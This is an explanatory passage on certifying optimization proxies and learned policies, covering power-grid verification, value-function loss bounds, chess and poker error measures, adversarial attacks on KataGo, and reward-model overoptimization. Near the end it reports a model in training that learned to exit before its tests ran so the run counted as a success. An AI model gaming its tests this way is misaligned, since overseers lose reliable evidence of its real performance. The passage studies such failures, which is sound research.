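For the crude proxy, the solver chooses a demand d and loads a and b, with a + b = d, to maximize 32d − 20a − 50b. At d = 100, a = b = 50 gives −300, while a = 100 and b = 0 gives 1,200. The maximum occurs at the cheapest split, although no constraint requires that split.

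This formulation also covers problems with whole-number decisions, to which the conditions for linear programs don't apply. Chen and colleagues used it to verify proxies for the knapsack problem. With 50 items, the solver finished when the bag's capacity and the items' values could vary by up to 10 percent, but not by up to 20 percent.

Dropping the inner optimization is valid only because a y with a lower objective value increases the quantity the verifier maximizes. *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem where that is not true. A neural network selects which power lines to switch off to reduce wildfire risk, and operators then adjust the generators so that as few customers as possible lose power. The verifier searches for the inputs that lead to the largest loss. If it could also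 choose the operators' response, it would choose a harmful one and exaggerate the damage. Chevalier and colleagues therefore relax the operators' problem to a convex one and replace that with its dual, which is a maximization like the verifier's problem.

### What the numbers for large grids measure

Chen and colleagues tested their method on proxies for grids with up to 1,354 buses. Each load could vary by 5 percent, and all loads together could rise or fall by a further percentage, which they set between 0 and 20. The solver had six hours for each problem.

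For the 300-bus grid with a common variation of 5 percent, the solver finished in about 10,500 seconds, or just under three hours, compared with about 17,600 seconds for the older formulation. The worst-case gap was 651,164 dollars. Not all of this is wasted fuel, because the model allows overloaded lines at a high price and the gap includes those penalties.

For the 1,354-bus grid with a common variation of 20 percent, the solver ran out of time. It had found a demand pattern for which the proxy's decision costs about 0.36 million dollars more than another feasible decision, and had proved that the gap never exceeds about 236 million dollars. The worst-case gap is between these two figures.

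The proxy's optimality gap at its worst input is 651,164 dollars. The difference between 0.36 million and 236 million dollars is the certified gap of the solver's own answer to the verification problem. Most of that difference may come from the solver's loose upper bounds, so we can't conclude that the proxy wastes close to 236 million dollars.

The lower figure can be misleading too. On the 300-bus grid with a common variation of 20 percent, the largest gap the solver found in six hours was 582,808 dollars. But the 20 percent range contains the whole 5 percent range, where the worst-case gap is at least 651,164 dollars, so its own worst case must be at least that large.

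A faster search can raise the lower figure. Chen and colleagues used a *gradient attack*, which repeatedly changes the demand in the direction that increases an estimate of the gap. On the 1,354-bus grid, it found a gap of 571,253 dollars in 76 seconds, and starting the solver from that point raised the figure to 578,732 dollars. But on the 118-bus grid with a variation of 20 percent, the attack found a gap of only 6,049 dollars, when the true worst case was 69,109 dollars.

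Such searches can show that a proxy is bad, but not that it is good. Chevalier and colleagues' method, which handles networks with more than nine million parameters, has the same limitation. It always found larger power losses than random sampling did, but it gives only a lower bound on the worst loss.

Other verifiers check for constraint violations rather than cost, so a proxy that passes can still choose a more expensive solution than necessary. *Scalable Exact Verification of Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Optimal Power Flow* (2024) proposes a faster method for large grids. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) builds bounds on the worst violation into training, so the network learns to keep those bounds small.

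### Certifying each answer

A proxy can have a terrible worst case and still be useful, provided that users can recognize its bad answers. Klamkin and colleagues argue that worst-case verification gives too pessimistic a picture, since it judges a proxy by inputs that may almost never occur. Their *hybrid solver* checks every answer as it arrives:

1. One network predicts a decision, and another predicts a dual solution, which gives a lower bound on the cost.
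2. The program computes the certified gap as a percentage of the lower bound.
3. If this certified gap is within the user's tolerance, the program returns the decision.
4. Otherwise it discards the prediction and calls an ordinary solver.

Suppose the networks predict loads of 99 and 51 megawatts and a price of 50 dollars for the demand of 150 megawatts. The decision costs 4,530 dollars an hour and the lower bound is 4,500, so the certified gap is 0.67 percent. The program accepts the decision if the tolerance is 1 percent. If the predicted price is 49 instead, the bound falls to 4,450 and the certified gap rises to 1.8 percent. The program then calls the solver, although the decision is as good as before. A poor dual prediction can therefore cause an unnecessary solver call, but it never makes the program accept a decision whose true gap exceeds the tolerance.

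The guarantee doesn't depend on how the networks were trained or on whether the input resembles the training data, but the speed does. On an unusual day, most answers might fail the check, so an operator with a deadline must have enough computing power to run the solver or accept a less certain answer.

Training needs no solved examples, because the certified gap measures how good a pair of predictions is. Klamkin and colleagues generate new demands for every round of training, about 100 million in all. In one version, they ignore any gap already below 1 percent during training and concentrate on the cases that would need the solver.

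The hybrid solver was tested on 240,000 new problems for each of three grids based on the European transmission system. The speedups below are for the version trained with a 1 percent target.

| Grid | Solver alone | Networks alone | Speedup at 0.5% tolerance | At 1% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,354 buses | 90.8 s | 0.03 s | 1.9 | 1,783 | 2,164 |
| 2,869 buses | 199.7 s | 0.09 s | 50 | 388 | 1,799 |
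| 9,241 buses | 711.2 s | 0.64 s | 64 | 925 | 1,113 |

The speedup depends almost entirely on how many answers fail the check. If the rejected problems take the solver an average amount of time, a speedup of 388 means that it had to solve only about 500 of the 240,000 problems, and a speedup of 1.9 means about half. Training without the 1 percent target gave better results at a tolerance of 0.5 percent, with speedups of 168, 109 and 82.

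The comparison is between networks on a powerful graphics processor and the open-source solver HiGHS on 24 ordinary processors, assuming the work divides perfectly among them. It leaves out training, which took 70 minutes for the largest grid. The solver could have finished almost six batches of 240,000 problems in that time, so the proxy saves time only for someone who solves many batches.

### What the certificate requires

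The predicted decision must be feasible, because an infeasible one can cost less than the optimum. Klamkin and colleagues use the repair rule described above to match supply and demand within the generators' limits. Limits on power lines are soft, as in the tests by Chen and colleagues, so each overload is allowed but adds a large penalty. A small certified gap therefore shows that the total of cost and penalties is close to the lowest possible total, but some lines may still be overloaded.

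The dual solution must also be feasible. For the two generators, the program can ensure this for any predicted price p by setting the other two dual variables to p − 20 and p − 50, replacing any negative value with zero. Klamkin and colleagues complete the dual solution of the full grid problem in a similar way.

A valid bound may still be too low to be useful. Better training can in principle close the gap for a linear program, but not always for a problem with on-or-off decisions. In the 80-megawatt problem with fixed costs, the relaxation gives a bound of 2,800 dollars and the best plan costs 3,100, so even that plan has a certified gap of 10.7 percent. A hybrid solver with a tolerance of 2 percent would therefore reject a perfect prediction. *Neural Certificate Pricing for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) separates such losses into a part that training can reduce and a structural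 part, which disappears only if the chosen kind of certificate can represent the optimum.

*Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (2025) computes bounds on the optimal value of a power grid problem without a trained network. It writes the problem in the same form as a neural network verification problem and applies interval bound propagation.

The certificate also needs a margin for rounding, because a graphics processor computes the cost and the lower bound in floating point. For a sum with one term for each of the 16,049 lines in the largest grid, the standard error bound in 32-bit arithmetic is about 0.1 percent of the terms' total magnitude. That takes up a tenth of a 1 percent tolerance, or more if large positive and negative terms nearly cancel. In 64-bit arithmetic the error bound is more than a hundred million times smaller. A careful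 implementation would compute the gap in 64-bit arithmetic and add an error bound to it before comparing it with the tolerance. It would also have to ensure that the dual solution stays feasible after rounding.

### What a clean test run shows

When a problem is too large to verify and has no useful dual, testing may be the only option. Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently, computes the proxy's gap on each with a slow but reliable solver, and calls a gap above 1 percent a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n tests without a failure, the tester can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

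With no failures in 20,000 tests, the limit is 0.015 percent. An operator who makes a decision every five minutes makes 105,120 a year, so this result allows about 16 failures a year. A single failure in n tests raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

The rule limits how often the proxy fails but not how bad the failures are. A proxy could pass all 20,000 tests and still waste a million dollars on another input. The rule also applies only if future inputs come from the same source as the tests. Tests drawn from ordinary days provide no limit on the failure rate during a heat wave or on inputs that an adversary chooses. If a developer retrains the proxy after a failure, the old tests are no longer independent of it, so the developer needs new ones.

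### Narrower intervals with less certainty

A certified gap may be large only because the lower bound is poor. In *Tightening Optimality Gap with Confidence through Conformal Prediction*, Li, Klamkin and colleagues (2025) use solved examples to estimate where the optimal cost probably lies. They use *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns past errors into intervals with a stated probability of containing the right answer.

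In a simple version, an operator has solved 99 problems exactly, and in 90 of them the proxy's decision cost at most 40 dollars more than the optimum. For a new problem, the proxy proposes a decision that costs 4,530 dollars, with a certified lower bound of 4,450. If the new problem comes from the same source as the others, its gap is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 gaps. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest, which means at most 40 dollars. The operator can replace the certified interval for the optimal cost, 4,450 to 4,530 dollars, with a 90 percent interval of 4,490 to 4,530.

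Li and colleagues consider four ways of building an interval from the proxy's upper and lower bounds, and choose the one that gives the narrowest intervals on average on the solved examples. For a 1,354-bus grid, the average width fell from 3.95 percent of the optimal cost to 1.04 percent, and the intervals contained the optimum in 89.7 percent of the test cases. For an 89-bus grid, the average width fell from 0.41 to 0.19 percent.

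Using the same examples to choose a method and set its width weakens the guarantee slightly. With 10,000 examples, the coverage Li and colleagues can prove for the version without a minimum width is a little over one percentage point below the target.

The 90 percent is an average over all problems from the same source, so it may not hold for a particular kind of problem. If a tenth of all problems come from winter evenings, the intervals could be wrong on every winter evening, right at all other times, and still reach 90 percent.

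Li and colleagues found an example of this in their own method. Among the 5 percent of cases with the tightest certified bounds, the basic version's intervals contained the optimum only about half the time. That version adjusted wide and narrow intervals by the same amount, which left little or nothing of the narrow ones. The final version sets a minimum width and keeps the certified interval wherever it is already narrower than that minimum.

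These intervals can help an operator decide which of many unfinished problems deserve more computing time. The operator still needs the certified interval to make a guarantee about a single decision. In the example, the chance that the optimum is below 4,490 dollars may be as high as 10 percent, but the optimum can't be below 4,450 dollars.

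## Judging policies and learned objectives

An optimization proxy approximates the solution to one problem at a time, and a dual solution can bound how far each answer's objective value is from the optimum. A chess program or a plant controller makes a long series of decisions, and each decision affects the situation it faces next. To judge such a system, we have to judge its whole *policy*, the rule that picks an action in every situation that can arise.

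### Value functions and the discount factor

Each situation is a *state*. At every step the policy picks an action, earns a reward and moves to another state, possibly at random. We add up the rewards of an endless run by first multiplying each one by gᵗ, where t is the number of steps before it arrives and the *discount factor* g is at least 0 and below 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and g is 0.99, the largest possible total is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

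A policy's *value function* gives the average discounted total reward that the policy earns from each state. The optimal value function V* gives the highest such average that any policy can earn. Anyone who knew V* could act optimally by looking one step ahead. For each action, they would add the expected reward to g times the average of V* over the possible next states, then take the action with the highest sum. V* is unknown for most problems, so programs use a learned estimate V instead. A policy that chooses actions this way using V is *greedy* with respect to V.

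### What a wrong estimate can cost

Suppose V is within e of V* in every state. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, prove that the greedy policy then earns at most 2ge/(1 − g) less than an optimal one:

1. Let L be the greedy policy's largest loss, and z the state where it occurs. In z, let a be an optimal action and b the greedy one.
2. With the estimate V, the sum for b is at least as high as the sum for a. Replacing V with V* changes each sum by at most ge, so with the true values b is at most 2ge worse than a.
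3. After b, the policy continues greedily instead of optimally. This costs at most L from the next state on, which discounting reduces to gL.
4. So L is at most 2ge + gL, which means that L is at most 2ge/(1 − g).

For g = 0.99, the bound is 198e. An error of 0.01 allows a loss of 1.98 out of a possible 100, but an error of 0.5 allows a loss of 99, which is nearly no guarantee. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) calls the bound pessimistic but finite. However, when rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100 anyway, so the bound is informative only if e is below about 0.505, roughly half the largest reward for a single step.

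Some problems come very close to the bound. Suppose a power plant is off. Leaving it off for an hour earns nothing, while switching it on earns 0.98 in that hour and in every later hour. The optimal total is 98 whether the plant is on or off. Let the learned estimates be 98.5 for "off" and 97.5 for "on", each wrong by about half a percent. The greedy policy compares two sums:

- Leave it off: 0 + 0.99 × 98.5 = 97.515
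- Switch it on: 0.98 + 0.99 × 97.5 = 97.505

It leaves the plant off. An hour later the comparison is the same, so the plant stays off forever and earns 0 instead of 98.

Singh and Yee also warn that a policy can fail completely and still have a small discounted loss. If g is 0.5 and the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal after ten steps, that reward is worth about 0.001 at the start, so a policy that never reaches the goal loses only that much.

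### The Bellman residual

Unlike e, the *Bellman residual* can be computed without knowing V*. A state's residual is the highest one-step sum that any action gives with V, minus V's own value for that state. The residual of V* is zero in every state. Let r be the largest absolute residual of V.

V* is then within r/(1 − g) of V. If the largest distance between them is D, looking one step ahead shrinks it to at most gD, and the residual adds at most r, so D is at most gD + r. The greedy policy's own value function is within r/(1 − g) of V by the same argument, because the greedy action gives the highest sum. The greedy policy therefore loses at most 2r/(1 − g), which is 200r for g = 0.99.

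The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* instead substitute the limit on e into the greedy bound, which gives 2gr/(1 − g)². This bound is also correct, but at g = 0.99 it equals 19,800r, which is 99 times looser.

In the plant example, the estimate for "off" is 98.5 but the highest sum is 97.515, so the residual is 0.985. The bound is 197, and a verifier would correctly withhold certification. Each sweep that replaces V in every state with that state's highest sum improves the estimate and multiplies the largest residual by at most g. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and the estimate starts at zero everywhere, the largest residual is initially at most 1. After 459 sweeps it is below 0.01, and the greedy policy loses at most 2.

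Computing the residual requires a known model of the environment, including the expected rewards and the probabilities of the next states. Observed transitions are a poor substitute. Suppose an action earns nothing and leads to a state worth 0 or 100 with equal probability. If V gives 49.5 for the current state, the residual is zero, yet every observation differs from V by 49.5. Averaging many observations from the same state would show that the residual is zero, but a real system may never visit the same state twice, and the largest residual may be in a state it has never visited.

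Even with a perfect model, there may be too many states to check. Rawat gives the example of deciding when to replace bus engines. At a billion operations a second, one sweep through the states takes 61 microseconds for one engine, three days for three, and 27 million years for five.

*Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the greedy bound to include the errors that a learned model adds. With an exact model, g = 0.99, e = 0.01 and values from 0 to 100, the limit on the loss is 1.98. It rises to about 12.1 if, in every state, the model's rewards are off by at most 0.001 and its next-state probabilities by at most 0.001 in total.

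### Chess endgames and Connect Four

Computers have calculated perfect play for some games, so we can count a learned program's mistakes. *Endgame tablebases* list the result of perfect play for chess positions with up to seven pieces. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) contrasts them with ordinary chess engines, which find strong moves in any position but mostly without an absolute guarantee.

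Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, compared two leading engines against such tablebases. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. The table shows how often the engines' neural networks made mistakes without search.

| Pieces besides the kings | Perfect result | Stockfish | Leela Chess Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
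| Queen against rook | Draw | 9.6% | 4.6% |
| Bishop and knight against pawn | Draw | 7.5% | 3.55% |
| Rook against pawn | Win | 3.56% | 1.17% |
| Queen and rook against pawn | Win | 0.26% | 1.14% |
| All endgames tested | Win | 1.47% | 1.32% |
| All endgames tested | Draw | 1.67% | 1.07% |

Small error rates add up over a game. If a program had a 1.32 percent chance of throwing away a win on each move, independently of the other moves, it would get through 50 moves without doing so only about half the time. In the four endgames that Sadmine and colleagues tested with a small amount of search, both engines made far fewer mistakes. The researchers also set both engines to a chess rating of 2850, so the figures may not describe either engine at full strength.

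Stockfish makes some mistakes that people rarely make. In positions with queen and rook against a pawn, 87 percent of its mistakes came when the pawn was under attack, compared with 57.5 percent of its correct moves.

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained a program to play Connect Four using the method behind DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The program agreed with a perfect solver on 78.5 percent of moves, but it made at least one mistake in each of its 60 test games. The solver ranks faster wins higher, so some of these mistakes may only have delayed a win. Adding the solver's choices to the training raised agreement to 84.9 percent, but the program still did not play a perfect game.

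The same addition worked better for Chomp, a game in which players take turns removing squares from a grid. On a 10-by-11 board, the program played all 60 games perfectly. But when Kong and colleagues gave it positions from random play, it found a perfect move in only 29 of 35. A policy that is perfect in the states it usually reaches can still be wrong in others, and an opponent may be able to steer it into those states.

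### Exploitability in poker

In a game, the worst case for a policy is an opponent who knows it and plays the best possible reply. A policy's *exploitability* is how far its average winnings against that opponent fall short of what perfect play guarantees. In rock-paper-scissors, perfect play guarantees an average of 0. A player who picks rock 40 percent of the time, and paper and scissors 30 percent each, loses an average of 0.1 points a round to someone who always picks paper, so the exploitability is 0.1.

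In *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved* (2015), Bowling, Burch and colleagues computed a strategy for a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes, using 4,800 processor cores for 68.5 days. A separate calculation then found the best reply to the strategy, taking into account every decision in the game. That reply wins an average of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the unit of stakes) per game, a figure called the strategy's exploitability. No opponent can win more than this on average, provided the program that calculated the figure is correct. Bowling and colleagues tested that program on small games and against independent calculations.

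They call the game "essentially" solved because luck would hide such a small weakness. Someone who played the best reply to the strategy 200 times an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million games, and the strategy would still have a 1 in 20 chance of coming out ahead.

The result also bounds the value of the game. The dealer's strategy wins at least 87.7 thousandths of a big blind per game on average, and the other player's strategy limits the dealer's average winnings to 89.7 thousandths. The value under perfect play lies between these two numbers, much as the optimal value of a minimization problem lies between a dual bound and the value of a feasible solution.

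### Worst-case play in Go

Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ states, far too many for such a calculation. An attacker can still show that a Go program is exploitable by training an opponent against it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) did this with KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The trained opponent plays badly by normal standards, but it gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, whose safety KataGo misjudges, and then captures the ring. The attack worked even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. One of the researchers learned to carry out the attack without a computer and beat several programs that are stronger than any human.

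The greedy bound assumes a limit on the error in *every* state. If the program's error exceeds that limit in even one kind of position, the bound no longer applies, however accurate the program is elsewhere.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. KataGo's developer had added examples of the attack to its training, and Tseng and colleagues trained new opponents against the resulting networks. They also put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. In both cases new opponents still won often:

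| Defended network | New opponent's method | KataGo's search per move | Opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 positions | 65% |
| KataGo of December 2023 | Gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 positions | 91% |
| KataGo of May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 positions | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 positions | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Long ring | 512 positions | 81% |

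KataGo already plays better than humans when it searches 64 positions. Training the opponent in the last row took less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the defended network.

The remaining repair changed the type of neural network. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs listed on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, all use convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues trained a strong Go program that uses a transformer instead, but ring attacks beat it too. They suspect that self-play training is the cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never reach the positions it misjudges.

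The repairs helped against known attacks. With enough search, the network from the nine rounds won more than 95 percent of games against the attackers used in its training. But a high score against old attackers didn't predict how it would do against a new one. The newest network tested dates from May 2024, so the tests don't show how well later versions of KataGo resist attacks.

### When the objective is an estimate

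The rules of Go define winning exactly, but no comparable rules define a helpful answer from a chatbot. Developers therefore collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a *reward model* to predict them. They then optimize the chatbot for the reward model's score, which is only an estimate of what people want.

If the estimated score of every possible decision is within d of its true score, we can still give a guarantee. Let x be a decision whose estimated score is within e of the highest estimated score, where e is now the decision's certified gap. Let y be the decision with the highest true score:

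1. The true score of x is at least its estimated score minus d.
2. The estimated score of x is at least the estimated score of y minus e.
3. The estimated score of y is at least its true score minus d.

Together, these show that the true score of x is within e + 2d of the best possible.

The loss can be as large as the bound allows. If two plans have true scores of 100 and 104, and d is 2, both can have an estimated score of 102, and an optimizer may pick the worse one. A better solver can reduce e to zero but can't reduce 2d.

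Errors in the estimated reward build up over the steps a policy takes. Singh and Yee show that if the estimate for each step is off by at most c, the upper bound on the greedy policy's loss grows by 2c/(1 − g), where g is the discount factor. With g = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step adds 2 to the bound.

### Why optimization finds the errors

A test on typical decisions gives little idea of how large d is, because an optimizer doesn't pick typical decisions. Suppose 1,000 answers are equally good, and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The answer with the highest estimated score is then the one with the largest positive error, and its estimated score is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above its true score.

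Rare flaws in a reward model are worse because small tests usually miss them. Suppose one answer in 10,000 gets the highest estimated score because of a defect in the model, although people would find it useless. A test on 100 random answers will miss the defect 99 percent of the time. A system that returns the highest-scoring of 10 answers will return a useless one about once in a thousand questions, and a system that chooses from 100,000 answers will do so almost every time.

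In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in language models. They used one large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimized answers for the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell. They measured optimization by the *KL divergence*, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9.

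With best-of-n selection, the gain in the large model's score followed the curve αk − βk², where k is the square root of the KL divergence. The gain peaks at k = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that k, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

The tests that developers use to score programs are estimates too. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model being trained on programming tasks had learned to exit before all the tests had run, and the early exit counted as a success.

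*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how much more training data helps. It again uses a large model as the judge, this time with 70 billion parameters, and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. Performance grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the limit on the KL divergence. Once K is well above log M, further optimization brings no gain. Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons doubles log M, which raises the maximum performance by only about 41 percent.

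This formula fits the experiments closely, but it can't be used to find the d required for a guarantee, because it describes overall performance and d limits the error for each answer. The judge is also a model, so the experiments don't measure how far its choices differ from people's.

### What a verifier can say when nobody knows d

A solver can still prove that a decision is within e of the highest estimated score, but a sound verifier has to return "unknown" on whether the decision is close to the true optimum. This is because an unchecked decision could have any true score, however many others people have checked, unless something else limits it.

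Measuring the chosen decision's true score can tighten the bound e + 2d. The bound contains d twice, once because the chosen decision may be worse than its estimate and once because another decision may be better than its estimate. The measurement removes the first uncertainty. For the second, the verifier needs an upper limit on the other decisions' true scores, which is sometimes obvious. If the true score is a percentage and the chosen decision measures 93, it is at most 7 points below the best, however bad the estimates are.

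Measuring both the chosen decision and the one in use today can prove that the chosen one is better, without any claim about the optimum. If the system gives many answers, the sample to measure has to come from those it returns after optimization. In the example with the defective reward model, measuring a handful of answers from the system that picks the best of 100,000 would expose the defect.

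A wrong estimate of the objective doesn't affect proofs of specifications that don't mention the objective, such as the proof that the two generators' loads add up to the demand.
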